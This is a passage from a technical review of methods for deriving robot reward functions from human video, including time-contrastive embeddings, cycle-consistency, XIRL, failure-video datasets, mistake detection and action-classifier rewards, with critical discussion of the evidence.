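where μᵢ⁺ and σᵢ⁺ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in frames from the stage, μᵢ⁻ and σᵢ⁻ are the same quantities in all other frames, and α is 5. A feature whose means differ by 1 and whose standard deviations are both 0.5 scores 4. One whose means differ by 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.3, scores 0.4. The method keeps the best 32 features, and rewards a new frame for having values close to those typical of the stage. Keeping few features matters: 32 to 64 worked well, but accuracy fell to zero from 8,192 upwards. An ordinary linear classifier that used all the features did slightly better, with an overlap of 75 per cent on new door videos, compared with 72 per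 cent for the selected features and 34 per cent for guessing.

Sermanet, Xu and Levine present their method as a simplified form of inverse reinforcement learning. In the full version, the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward, and calculating it requires comparing the demonstration with everything else the person could have done. They drop that comparison by assuming that any sequence of images is physically possible and that every feature in every frame is independent of the others. These assumptions make a dozen clips enough. But they also discard the evidence about rejected alternatives that distinguishes one objective from another, so the method instead learns how each stage looks.

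The final reward ignores the first stage and lets each later stage earn up to twice as much as the one before it. The researchers tested it on door opening, using a real robot arm with a two-finger gripper and a camera above its shoulder. Someone first guided the arm through the movement by hand, which produced a starting policy that opened the door about one time in ten. Training then ran for 11 rounds of 10 attempts. The arm learned to open the door consistently with rewards learned from videos of people or of other doors, and it learned about as fast as or faster than an arm rewarded by a sensor in the handle. The reward trained only on videos of people also reached its maximum when the robot opened the door, although those videos showed no robot arm.

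The experiment was a fairly easy test of the reward, because the hand-guided movement already worked some of the time and the score only had to distinguish better variations from worse ones. The camera viewpoint was also fixed, the researchers cropped the images to the door, and all demonstrations went through the same stages in the same order. The researchers tested pouring only on recordings, and in one video the reward stayed flat while a fairly transparent liquid filled a transparent glass.

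### Following the clip moment by moment

A reward that works from any camera angle needs an embedding in which the same event has nearly the same numbers from every side. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained one using time as the only label. Two people film the same scene at once with smartphones, one from a steady viewpoint and the other while moving around. Training picks a frame, called the anchor, and compares it with two others. The positive is the frame that the other phone recorded at the same instant. The negative comes from a different moment in the same sequence. If *f* computes the embedding, training adjusts the network until

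‖*f*(anchor) − *f*(positive)‖² + *m* < ‖*f*(anchor) − *f*(negative)‖²

The squared distance to the negative must exceed the squared distance to the positive by at least the margin *m*, set to 0.2. If the squared distances are 0.3 to the positive and 0.4 to the negative, the inequality fails because 0.3 + 0.2 is more than 0.4, and training pushes the negative away or pulls the positive closer.

The positive often looks quite different from the anchor because the angle, scale and background have changed, while the negative may look almost identical. Comparing overall appearance would therefore tend to match the anchor with the negative. To satisfy the inequality, the network has to encode things that both cameras record and that change over time, such as the tilt of the bottle or the position of the hand.

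There is also a single-camera version, which takes its positive from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and its negative from more than 0.4 seconds away. This works with ordinary video, but the training doesn't require two viewpoints to agree.

Sermanet and colleagues tested both versions on 30 new pouring videos by matching each frame to its nearest neighbour in another video. The average error, relative to the length of the stage, was 19 per cent for the two-camera version, 26 per cent for the one-camera version and 28 per cent for frames picked at random. The two-camera version matched frames less reliably on whether the receiving cup contained liquid than on whether the hand was touching the bottle, which is a weakness because the purpose of the task is to fill the cup. Matched frames differed on hand contact in 8 per cent of cases and on liquid in 32 per cent, compared with an expected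 48 per cent on liquid for random matches.

To turn the embedding into a reward, the method compares the robot's camera image at step *t* with the human clip at the same step. If **v**ₜ is the embedding of the human frame and **w**ₜ that of the robot frame, the reward is

R = −*a*‖**w**ₜ − **v**ₜ‖² − *b*√(*c* + ‖**w**ₜ − **v**ₜ‖²)

with constants *a*, *b* and *c*. The first term gives strong corrections when the two scenes are far apart. The second has more influence when they are close, and helps to refine the end of the movement.

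In the main experiment, a robot arm learned to pour beads from one cup into another using a single video of a person pouring liquid, filmed from an arbitrary viewpoint. The arm started with random movements, whereas the door experiment had a hand-guided start. After 10 rounds of 10 pours, it consistently transferred most of the beads. With a different human video, it took 20 rounds. The arm did not learn the task with rewards from the single-camera version or from ordinary image features. The policy also received each embedding as input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the embedding's effect as a reward.

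The robot could follow a single clip, but training the embedding required about an hour of other footage. A third of it showed people pouring, another third showed people moving, tipping and spilling things, and the rest showed robot arms handling cups. The researchers found the robot footage important for matching human scenes to robot scenes. No one had to label corresponding frames, but this kind of matching depends on having video of both people and robots.

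The same embedding also let a robot copy people's posture without any reward. A second network learned to predict the robot's joint positions from images of the robot, and then received images of people. The average error, as a share of each joint's full range, was 42 per cent for random poses, 39 per cent with training on the robot's own images alone, and 32 per cent once the time-contrastive embedding was added. Training on poses that people had matched to the robot's by hand gave 33 per cent. These gains are modest, although zero error was impossible because human and robot bodies differ and people disagreed about how to imitate the robot. Copying posture also doesn't teach a robot the purpose of a movement, such as what a crouching person was reaching for.

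The pouring reward still works when the camera changes, but the robot has to match the person's pace to score highest. If the person fills the cup in three seconds and the robot needs six, the robot's cup is only half full at three seconds, and the reward penalises it even if it is pouring perfectly. The method also trained a separate network for each task, and its successful version needed synchronised cameras, which rules out most video on the internet.

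### Counting the steps that remain

A clip can also supply a value for each frame without a second camera. Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, assume that the last frame earns a reward of 1, that all earlier frames earn 0, and that the person finished as quickly as possible. In a clip of *T* frames numbered from 0, the value of frame *t* is then

V(*s*ₜ) = γ^(*T* − *t* − 1)

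Each frame's value is the discount factor γ raised to the number of steps left. With γ = 0.9, the five frames of the drawer clip have values of 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A network learns to predict these values from the images and can then score scenes it has not been trained on.

Edwards and Isbell use the values in two ways. The first changes Q-learning, a method in which an agent repeatedly corrects its estimate of how good an action is. Normally the agent corrects towards the reward plus its discounted estimate for the best next action, but that next-action estimate is still changing. Edwards and Isbell replace the discounted estimate with γV(*s′*), where *s′* is the next state and V is the value learned from the video, which stays fixed. The second use is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so each move receives a shaping reward of γV(*s′*) − V(*s*). This reward is zero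 for a step along the person's path and −0.081 for waiting at the half-closed drawer.

Here the shaping reward can define the task without a separate task reward. The learned value stays at 1 at the finish instead of dropping to zero, so the robot gets the largest total reward by finishing as soon as possible. However, errors in the learned value matter again, because a scene wrongly given a value of 1 becomes as good a place to end as the real goal.

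Edwards and Isbell provided little evidence from human video. They trained separately on 10 clips of pouring and 60 clips of people picking things up, and the predicted values rose through an unseen clip of each task. They trained agents only in CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and did not use the values from the human clips to train a robot. The CoinRun values came from 1,000 demonstration episodes played by another trained agent. Both ways of using them led to faster learning on new, easy levels than the game's own reward did, which supports learning values from expert play.

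The labels also depend on how fast each person works. A half-full glass might be 5 frames from the end of one clip and 20 from the end of another. With γ = 0.9, its value would be 0.59 in the first and 0.12 in the second. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict about 0.36 if the two images looked alike and the clips were equally common. If a person stops halfway through to answer a question, every earlier frame gets a lower value, even though no more of the task remained at those frames.

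### Finding the same moment in another video

When two people pour at different speeds, their videos are best compared by matching frames that show the same point in the task. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) trains an embedding to find such pairs without labels. The method finds the nearest neighbour in clip B of a frame from clip A, then finds that neighbour's nearest neighbour in A. If this returns the original frame, the frame is cycle-consistent. Training increases the number of cycle-consistent frames.

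A trip can go wrong in pouring videos because the person holds the bottle upright both before and after pouring. If the embedding mainly reflects the bottle, frame 2 of clip A, before the pour, may match a frame from after the pour in clip B. Matching that frame back to clip A then gives frame 8, six frames from where the trip started. Training can reduce this error by making the embedding encode how full the glass is, which differs before and after the pour.

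Picking the nearest frame is an all-or-nothing choice, and neural networks need an error that changes gradually. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore replace the neighbour with a weighted average. If *u*ᵢ is the embedding of the starting frame, each frame *v*ⱼ of clip B has a weight proportional to exp(−‖*u*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖²), so close frames count for much more than distant ones. The weighted average is a point ṽ. On the way back, each frame *u*ₖ of clip A receives a weight βₖ in the same manner, according to its distance from ṽ. The mean position μ = Σβₖ*k* is where the trip is expected to end, and σ² measures how widely the weights are spread around it. Training minimises

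(*i* − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ

where λ sets how strongly to favour a concentrated answer. The concentration matters. On pouring videos, Kendall's rank correlation between matched frames was 0.85 with this formula and 0.61 with the squared distance alone.

A cycle can close even when the match is wrong. If an embedding matched the frames of one clip to those of the other in reverse order, every frame would still return to itself. Kendall's correlation detects this error because it measures whether the matches keep the order of the frames.

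When the networks learned from the videos alone, cycle-consistency reached a correlation of 0.75 on pouring, compared with 0.66 for single-camera time-contrastive training. These correlations correspond to about 88 and 83 per cent of frame pairs in the right order. When the networks started from pretrained image features, the time-contrastive method scored slightly higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.85 for cycle-consistency. Training with both methods gave 0.88. Better starting features could therefore also supply much of the advantage that cycle-consistency had when the networks learned from the videos alone.

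The embedding also reduced the need for labels. For golf swings and tennis serves, a classifier built on it recognised the phases of the action about as well with one labelled video as ordinary supervised training did with 50. Dwibedi and colleagues note that Kendall's correlation assumes that frames don't repeat, which makes it a poor measure for slow or periodic motion. Repetition also makes the matching harder. When someone stirs a pot, the third turn of the spoon may look the same as the eighth in a single image.

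### Distance to the finished scene

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, turned cycle-consistency into a reward for robots with different bodies. They train the embedding φ on videos of several bodies doing one task, without telling it which body is in which video. They then average the embeddings of all the final frames to get a goal point *g*, and score any scene *s* by its distance from that point:

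*r*(*s*) = −‖φ(*s*) − *g*‖²/κ

The constant κ is the average distance between the first frames and *g*, and it keeps the rewards in a range that suits training. Because the formula doesn't include time, a robot receives the same score for the same scene whether it moves slowly or quickly, and it doesn't have to follow a particular clip.

To test this, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which one of four agents sweeps three blocks into a zone. Three of the agents are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a round body with two gripping arms. The long stick can sweep all three blocks at once and takes 48 steps on average, compared with 60 for the medium stick and 82 for the short one. The gripper often moves one block at a time and takes 111. With a reward based on comparing the gripper and the long stick step by step, the stick would finish before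 the gripper was halfway through.

In the main test, the embedding learned from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three bodies, and the fourth body then trained on the resulting reward. Zakka and colleagues report learning curves averaged over five runs, in which all four bodies learned faster with XIRL than with the other learned rewards. Those included a classifier that recognises final frames and a time-contrastive embedding with the same distance-to-goal formula. The bodies also learned at least as fast with XIRL as with the environment's true reward, which counts the blocks in the zone and so gives no credit for pushing a block towards it.

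The result is good evidence that a score can transfer between bodies that use different strategies, since the policies received exact positions as input and the images affected them only through the reward. But the scene was simple and fully visible from above, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they contained none of the hesitation or clutter of human video. There were also many demonstrations, with 3,000 used for each embedding.

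A second test used videos of people to help a simulated Sawyer robot arm learn to push a puck to a target. The embedding learned only from real recordings of people pushing objects, and the arm then trained in simulation for 200,000 steps. It learned in fewer steps than an arm given only the environment's reward for success, and in fewer than an arm trained with Reinforcement Learning with Videos, an earlier method that required people to label matching human and robot frames. The second comparison calls for some caution because Zakka and colleagues took the older method's results from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

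The people in those recordings also seem to have constrained their movements to imitate the robot, since Zakka and colleagues describe their own dataset, X-REAL, as free of this constraint. X-REAL contains 93 clips of people moving five pens into one cup and then another, using bare hands, tongs, tweezers and other tools. Average times range from 11 seconds with a five-fingered hand to 38 seconds with a pair of clamps. When a person left the pens in the first cup, the learned reward ended at about half its level for a completed run. No robot trained on this reward, and XIRL as a whole had not yet been tried on a physical robot.

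Rewarding resemblance can also give credit to failed attempts. When a simulated arm ran into a drawer instead of opening it, the reward rose because the arm had moved towards the drawer. Zakka and colleagues consider this useful guidance, and early in training it may be. It would be less useful if a robot could get most of the reward by staying near the handle. All the demonstrations were successful, so the embedding had no examples of scenes that looked promising but led to failure.

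Averaging the final frames also requires finished scenes to look alike, so it suits videos filmed at a single tabletop. If the videos come from twenty kitchens with different sinks, the average may lie far from the embedding of any actual sink with a cup in it.

### From one task to many

Each of these methods needed new training for each new task, either of a few stage classifiers or of a whole embedding. HOLD and VIP, from 2022, extended learning from temporal order to videos of many tasks. By 2026, most of the field had moved towards the reusable evaluators that Liang and colleagues count, which take the task as an input. As in the 2016 work, these evaluators start from features that a large network learned for other purposes.

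*Event2Reward* still uses the shaping reward from *Perceptual Values from Observation*, but only adds it to the environment's own reward, so an error in the video model can't redefine the task. *Rank-Then-Act* uses a rank correlation as the reward, which avoids the problem of pace because a run that takes twice as long can still score 1 if its progress scores rise from start to finish.

Researchers also align human and robot demonstrations outside reward learning. In their 2026 review of first-person video, Wang and colleagues list this as one way to use such footage, along with pretraining on it and, more recently, learning latent actions from it. They treat converting hand movements directly into robot trajectories as a separate approach.

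Rewards based on temporal order still have trouble with tasks that can be done in more than one way. If one person lays a table with the fork first and another with the knife first, a scene with only a fork has no true counterpart in the second video, but cycle-consistency training must still match it to something. Some variety is manageable, as in X-MAGICAL, where the long stick can move the blocks together and the gripper often moves them one at a time. Either way, the number of blocks in the zone only has to go up. In cooking or repair, a person may have to take something apart before putting it together, so a scene can look further from the finished state just after a necessary step. Later methods, from 2023 onwards, handle some of these tasks by dividing them into steps and rewarding each one.

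## Failed and unintended actions as evidence of intent, from 2019

The rewards in the previous section came from clips of people succeeding, so training could treat the last frame as the goal. When someone fails, the last frame shows an outcome they didn't want, but how they fail and what they do next can reveal more about their aim than a success would. In 2019, computer-vision researchers published a large collection of such failures, and later work drew on a 1995 experiment with toddlers.

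### Finishing what an adult could not

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five purpose-built toys. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a cylinder with a string of beads to drop into it. Ten children watched an adult complete the intended act with each toy three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times, because his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. He gave no sign in words or expression that he had failed. In one control group, the adult handled the toys for as long but didn't attempt the acts, and in the other the children saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

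| What the children saw | Trials in which they produced the intended act |
|---|---|
| Completed acts | 76% |
| Failed attempts | 80% |
| Handling without an attempt | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures took an average of 5.1 seconds to produce the act, compared with 4.0 seconds for those who had seen it completed. The differences in time and success were not statistically significant. In the handling group, nine of the ten children copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. So toddlers copy odd movements, but those who watched the failed attempts mostly did what the adult seemed to be trying to do.

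The children might have worked out the target from where the failed attempts landed. For a toy with a button, the adult's stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. Meltzoff tested whether movement alone was enough by showing the dumbbell to 60 more children. After watching a person's hands slip off it, 60 per cent pulled it apart, compared with 10 per cent after mechanical pincers made the same movements. This suggests that the children saw an aim only in the person. However, no group watched the machine succeed, so the children may instead have been less inclined to copy machines.

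A failure can help distinguish what a person wanted from what happened, because their response depends on what they wanted. If someone drops beads into a cylinder, they may have wanted them there or just wanted to let go of them. If the beads land on the table instead, someone who only wanted to let go has no reason to try again. Suppose a person with that aim would repeat the movement one time in ten, while a person who wanted the beads in the cylinder would repeat it nine times in ten. Each retry then multiplies the odds in favour of the cylinder by nine, so two retries turn even odds into 81 to 1. A clip that stops at the first miss lacks this evidence. Retries can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same response. Someone who drops a cup on the way to the sink and picks it up again may want to wash it or fill it.

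Showing children the aim first may also help them learn from a successful demonstration. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, 70 infants aged 16 months could reach a toy car only with a rake. Some first saw the experimenter stretch towards the car and say she couldn't get it, then saw her use the rake. The editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that these infants were more likely to learn to use the rake than those who saw only the demonstration.

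### Marking when an action goes wrong

*Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2019) uses clips from YouTube channels that compile "fail" videos. Software split the compilations at scene changes, and the researchers discarded scenes shorter than 3 seconds or longer than 30. This left 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total, with a median length of 7.6 seconds.

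Three paid online workers marked the moment in each clip when a person's actions became unintentional. The median standard deviation of their marks was about half a second. The researchers removed clips in which most workers saw no failure, or in which the failure came at the very beginning or end. They used 7,368 labelled clips for training and 6,739 for testing.

The dataset has three tasks. In classification, a model labels a one-second window as intentional action, unintentional action or the transition between them. In localisation, it finds the transition in the whole clip. In anticipation, it predicts a failure 1.5 seconds ahead.

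To reduce the need for labels, Epstein and colleagues first trained a network to recognise playback speed by identifying whether 16 frames had been sampled at 4, 8, 16 or 30 frames per second. This requires some knowledge of how long events usually take, which also helps in recognising accidents. A person who sits down slowly probably meant to, while one who drops suddenly into a chair may have fallen.

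The table shows how often each method placed the transition close enough to a worker's mark. The strongest model started from a network trained on Kinetics, a collection of more than 600,000 videos labelled with the action they show.

| Method | Within 1 second | Within 0.25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Another human worker | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Kinetics training, then further training on failures | 75.9% | 46.7% |
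| Video-speed training | 65.3% | 36.6% |
| The same guess for every clip | 53.1% | 21.0% |

The fixed guess does well because failures tend to happen near the middle of these clips. A model could therefore be learning partly how people edit fail videos. After further training on the labelled failures, the Kinetics model reached 64 per cent on classification and the video-speed model reached 62 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for chance. On anticipation they reached 60 and 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance.

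In 2019, the models had the most trouble with failures caused by the environment, such as slipping on ice, or by sudden interventions, such as a bird swooping in. They also did poorly when a person did not know something, such as that fire is hot. They did better in scenes with several people, probably because a collision is easier to see than a false belief.

### From the moment of failure to a goal

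None of the three tasks requires inferring what the person was trying to do. *Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) addresses this problem with a model trained on the Oops! videos. The model divides each video into one-second clips, and a convolutional network computes an embedding φᵢ of the motion in clip *i*. A Transformer network then turns these embeddings into new ones, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, each of which depends on the whole sequence. The new embeddings together form the video's trajectory.

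Training uses the marked failure time but no description of the goal. The model must say whether each clip comes before, during or after the failure. It must also recognise sequences that the researchers have disrupted by swapping two parts or inserting footage from another video. The total loss is

L = L_fail + 0.5 L_order

where L_fail measures errors on the first task and L_order measures errors on the second.

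Epstein and Vondrick tested whether the trajectories contained information about goals. They asked workers what the goal in each video was and what went wrong, and software reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". They then froze the main model and trained one linear layer to predict these words from the trajectory. The trajectories came from a model trained without goal labels, but naming the goals required 4,675 videos with written descriptions.

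Their method of correcting a failure changes the embeddings and leaves the video alone. For each clip that the model classifies as unintentional, they compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to φ has the largest effect on the model's output. They then adjust φ in small steps to reduce

J = max(0, L_order(φ′) − L_order(φ)) + 2 Σ L_fail(φ′ᵢ)

Here φ′ is the adjusted version. The first term penalises changes that make the sequence less coherent, and the second is small when the model classifies the clips as intentional. The process stops after 25 steps or when the classification changes. If the video shows someone spilling groceries, the corrected trajectory should resemble one in which the person carries them safely.

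The correction had a small effect, with the labelled goal appearing among the word layer's top five predictions 1.6 percentage points more often and the labelled failure 3.3 points less often. With Kinetics embeddings, the same procedure changed these figures by 0.4 and 0.3 points. Such gradients are also commonly used to trick image classifiers into giving wrong labels, so a corrected trajectory that the model classifies as intentional may not represent the person's goal. The 1.6-point increase is a better measure of movement towards that goal than the model's classification.

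### Whether failures teach more than successes

Epstein and Vondrick conclude that failures are crucial for learning about goals. They compared their model with a network trained to recognise actions in Kinetics, where people mostly succeed.

| Embeddings | Correct first prediction, averaged over the three words | Correct word in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory model, trained on failures | 36.3% | 62.3% |
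| Convolutional network, trained on failures | 33.5% | 60.3% |
| Convolutional network, trained on Kinetics | 30.0% | 63.2% |
| Random | 30.4% | 51.3% |

The failure-trained model does better than the Kinetics model on first predictions. But random embeddings match the Kinetics model there, probably because the word layer can score well just by predicting common words. On the top five predictions, random embeddings fall well behind, and the failure-trained model does slightly worse than the Kinetics model. The failure-trained model's first prediction got the whole triple right only 3.3 per cent of the time.

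The models compared differ in architecture as well as training data. The convolutional network trained on the same failures classified 59.4 per cent of clips correctly, while the trajectory model reached 77.9 per cent, so much of the trajectory model's advantage seems to come from considering the whole video. The failure-trained models also had the advantage of training on clips from Oops!, the dataset used to test them. The paper does not train the trajectory model on successes alone, which would be a fair test. Its results usefully show that training on a few thousand failures, each with one marked time, can be competitive with training on a much larger set of labelled successes, but they fall well short of showing that failures are crucial.

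*Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) replaced free descriptions of goals with categories, which are easier to score. Its dataset, W-Oops, contains about 2,100 of the Oops! videos, each labelled with one of 44 intended acts and one of 30 unintended ones. In one example, a man swings a bat at a ball and lands on his face. An ordinary action classifier labels the scene "faceplant", while W-Oops also records that he was trying to hit the ball.

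The model learns from labels for the intended and unintended acts that don't include when either occurs. It assigns each moment a separate weight for each act. Training penalises overlap between the two sets of weights and favours putting the intended act first. The model's mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of the categories, was 53 for intended acts and 41 for unintended ones, against about 3 for chance. But the evaluators could discard any video whose goal seemed ambiguous, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

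### Mistakes measured against instructions

When someone follows a recipe or assembles a machine, the instructions specify what should happen, so annotators don't have to guess. This changes what counts as an error. The survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) notes that a step can look reasonable by itself and still be wrong because it comes at the wrong time.

*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several datasets that define mistakes in different ways. Annotations for Assembly101 mark each assembly step as correct, a mistake or a correction. HoloAssist covers incorrect actions in a range of real-world tasks, and CaptainCook4D includes deliberate and natural cooking errors.

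EgoPER, a set of 389 cooking videos, also distinguishes types of error. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) gives examples. Stirring with a knife instead of a spoon is a modification, and adding raisins that the recipe doesn't mention is an addition. Pouring water into the wrong bowl is a slip, because the step fails to achieve its goal, and moving the water to the right bowl is a correction. Slips followed by corrections are the closest equivalent to Meltzoff's failed attempts, but only 143 of EgoPER's 4,741 labelled segments are slips and 42 are corrections.

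Some of the older accuracy figures mean little. One common test on Assembly101 cuts each video at the first mistake and treats the last step a method detects as the mistake. Wen and colleagues got a perfect score on it with a rule that reports two events at fixed times and doesn't use the video. They tested their own detector on complete recordings instead. The last column of the table gives the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen mistake above a randomly chosen correct step. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

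| Dataset | Activity | Steps that are mistakes | Mistake scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D | Cooking | 32% | 55% |
| IndustReal | Assembly | 9% | 63% |
| HoloAssist | Mixed tasks | 5% | 67% |
| IMPACT | Disassembly | 10% | 57% |

These were the best results among the four methods compared. With a threshold set to allow about one false alarm every ten minutes, the detector caught 15 per cent of mistakes on CaptainCook4D and 3 per cent on HoloAssist. Allowing one false alarm a minute raised the CaptainCook4D figure to 84 per cent, but a rule that only counted steps caught 83 per cent.

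Feldman and colleagues report much better results on EgoPER. They trained a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters that takes the recipe and the video as input. Its F1 score, which balances missed detections against false ones, was 84 per cent averaged over mistakes and correct steps. Without the extra training, the model scored 9 per cent on F1 but 89 per cent on accuracy, because most steps are correct and it rarely flagged a mistake.

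The two sets of results come from different data and scoring methods, and the EgoPER test was narrower. It covered the same five recipes as the training videos, and only 25 of its 58 videos contained mistakes. The researchers had also moved most of the videos with mistakes into the training and validation sets, because the official training set contains none. Slips remained difficult to detect, as the model found 11 of 19 and wrongly labelled 9 other segments as slips. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) tests models more broadly, with questions about errors in 31 activities.

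### Using failures in a reward

None of these video studies trained an agent with its model. Epstein and Vondrick used their corrected trajectories to predict words and retrieve similar videos, while Feldman and colleagues and Wen and colleagues aim to help people notice their mistakes. Reward training does use failures from robot data. Examples include vision-language models trained on real or synthetic robot failures, and the error labels in ReSTEP.

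Clips of people failing at a task could improve the rewards from the previous section. If someone drops beads beside a cylinder and the clip ends, a model that labels progress by time will give the final frame a score of 1. If the clip were labeled a failure, training could give that frame a low score instead, and the reward model could learn that beads beside the cylinder don't count as success, however close they are. XIRL's demonstrations were all successful, so its reward model could not learn this from them.

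A failure detector would make a poor reward by itself, because a robot could avoid failure by standing still. Combined with a progress estimate, it could penalise attempts that go wrong, but a detector that misses 8 of 19 slips would leave many unpenalised. Differences between human and robot motion add another problem, because a network that associates sudden motion with accidents might not detect one when a robot arm slowly pushes a cup off a table.

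### What the labels say about intent

People who compile fail videos choose failures that viewers can recognise within seconds. Ordinary errors can be harder to see, since someone who puts salt in their tea instead of sugar appears to be doing what they intended. The Oops! models seem to use more than the amount of movement, since a model given only that information placed 51 per cent of transitions within a second, compared with 65 per cent for the video-speed model. But every test clip contains a failure, so the localisation test doesn't show how often a model would raise a false alarm in an ordinary kitchen.

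The labels also record what observers thought. Workers agreed closely about when things went wrong in the Oops! videos, but nobody asked the people on film what they had intended. Someone who falls off a raft may have planned the fall for the camera. Epstein and colleagues cite research in which slow motion made actions seem more intentional, so a label can depend on playback speed as well as on what the person did. Even in Meltzoff's experiment, the adult was only pretending to try, so the toddlers inferred the aim he was acting out rather than his real aim, which was to fail.

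Instructions reduce guesswork, but they specify what the task requires, which may differ from what the person wants. For example, volunteers who made deliberate errors for CaptainCook4D did what they intended. Someone who adds raisins to their oatmeal gets the label "addition" whether they misremembered the recipe or just like raisins.

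## Action-recognition classifiers as rewards, from 2020

The people in the Something-Something videos were each given a description, such as "pushing something from left to right", and filmed themselves acting it out, so the intended action in each clip is known. An action-recognition network trained on these clips learns to pick the right description for a new one. From 2020, researchers used such networks as reward functions. A camera records the robot as it moves, and the reward is the probability that the network assigns to the description of the desired task.

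### Labels that leave the object open

The labels in earlier video datasets mostly named whole activities, such as a sport or getting out of a car. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) object that a network can often recognise these activities from a single frame. Their labels are 174 templates with slots for objects, such as "dropping [something] into [something]", and each clip lasts two to six seconds. The second version of the dataset, which the robot researchers below used, has about 220,000 clips.

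These labels suit a reward because many of them describe what happens to the object, and a gripper can push a box from left to right just as a hand can. The open slot also means that clips with the same label show the same change happening to shoes, cups and books, so the object's appearance is a poor guide to the label. Goyal and colleagues give the example of "opening". A door, a zip and a mouth look nothing alike, but in each case parts move aside to reveal what is behind them. A network that has learned to recognise this change has some chance of recognising a robot opening a drawer that was not in its training clips.

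A clip also shows the starting scene, which a picture of the result leaves out. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, mention moving two objects apart. If the last frame shows two cups 20 centimetres apart, the robot may have separated them or never touched them.

The probability is an odd quantity to maximise, though, because the probabilities of the classifier's 174 labels sum to 1, so the score for one label depends on how well the others fit. Suppose a robot pushes a cup to the right, towards a plate. "Pushing something from left to right" and "moving something closer to something" are both correct, and if the network gives them equal probability, neither can score above 0.5. The robot could then raise its reward by steering the cup away from the plate, even though the task doesn't require it.

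### Training an arm on the classifier's score

Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020), in *Concept2Robot*, trained a simulated robot arm this way on 78 tasks, without steering a robot to collect demonstrations or writing a reward for each task. They began with a separate policy for every task. The policy receives an image of the starting scene and a written instruction, and plans the whole movement before the arm starts. Singh and Liao, in *Concept2Robot 2.0*, who reran part of the work, give the equation for the movement:

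ÿ = *k*ₚ(*g* − *y*) − *k*_d ẏ + *f*

Here *y* is the pose of the hand, ẏ its velocity and ÿ its acceleration. The first term pulls the hand towards a goal pose *g* like a spring, the second slows it down, and *f* is an extra force that can change at every time step. *g* and *f* each have seven numbers, which cover position, orientation and the opening of the gripper. The policy chooses *g* once and *f* for each of 49 steps, 350 numbers in all. The arm then carries out the plan without new observations, the simulator renders the run as a video, and the classifier scores the video once.

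That single score doesn't show which of the 350 numbers to change. A second network, the critic, therefore learns to predict the score *r* of a plan *a* in a scene *s* by reducing the squared error (*r* − Q(*s*, *a*))², and training shifts the policy towards plans that the critic predicts will score highly. Each attempt consists of one decision and one reward, so Q is the expected score for that attempt and includes no later rewards.

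According to Singh and Liao, one task usually took 100,000 attempts and weeks of training. In the second stage, a single policy learned to imitate all the specialised policies and choose its movement based on the instruction. Shao and colleagues report that this policy learned a large percentage of the 78 tasks and handled variations in the scene and some new but similar instructions.

A high score from the classifier may not mean that the arm did the task, so Shao and colleagues measured success with a separate check for each task, such as whether the grasped object ended up behind the other one. Singh and Liao used the same classifier but changed the policy to process the scene and the instruction with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

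| Task | Success, original policy | Success, policy with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing something from left to right | 95% | 99.8% |
| Pulling something from left to right | 88% | 99% |
| Moving something closer to something | 88% | 75% |
| Putting something behind something | 51% | 63% |

The CLIP policies had only a tenth as many training attempts, which may explain the drop in the third row. In the last row, the same reward produced a policy that succeeded 12 percentage points more often, though it still failed more than a third of the time. Some of the original failures therefore came from how the policy perceived the scene.

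### Comparing a robot's clip with a person's

Chen and colleagues used the same type of video network as Shao and colleagues, but trained it to compare two clips instead of scoring one clip for a label. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) outputs the probability that both clips show the same task. When DVD serves as a reward, one clip shows a person doing the task and the other shows the robot, so a user can specify a task such as turning a tap by filming themselves doing it.

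Each training example contains a clip *d*, another clip *d*⁺ of the same task, and a clip *d*⁻ of a different task. Training maximises the average of

log R(*d*, *d*⁺) + log(1 − R(*d*, *d*⁻))

If DVD gives 0.9 to the matching pair and 0.2 to the other, the sum is about −0.33. Outputting 0.5 for both pairs would give −1.39, and perfect outputs would give 0. The dataset's labels still determine which clips match, but DVD doesn't have to predict which task a clip shows. This stage trains only the small network that compares the clips. The encoder that turns each clip into an embedding was already trained to classify Something-Something clips, and its weights stay fixed.

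In simulation, the robot data consisted of 120 clips of an arm for each of three tasks. Each of the nine human tasks had between 853 and 3,170 clips, so human clips outnumbered robot clips by more than 20 to 1. If training drew clips at random, DVD could do well while learning almost nothing about robots. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each clip in a training example a 50% chance of being a robot clip. For a task that both people and the robot perform, about half of the matching pairs then contain one human clip and one robot clip, so DVD has to learn features that a hand and a gripper have in common.

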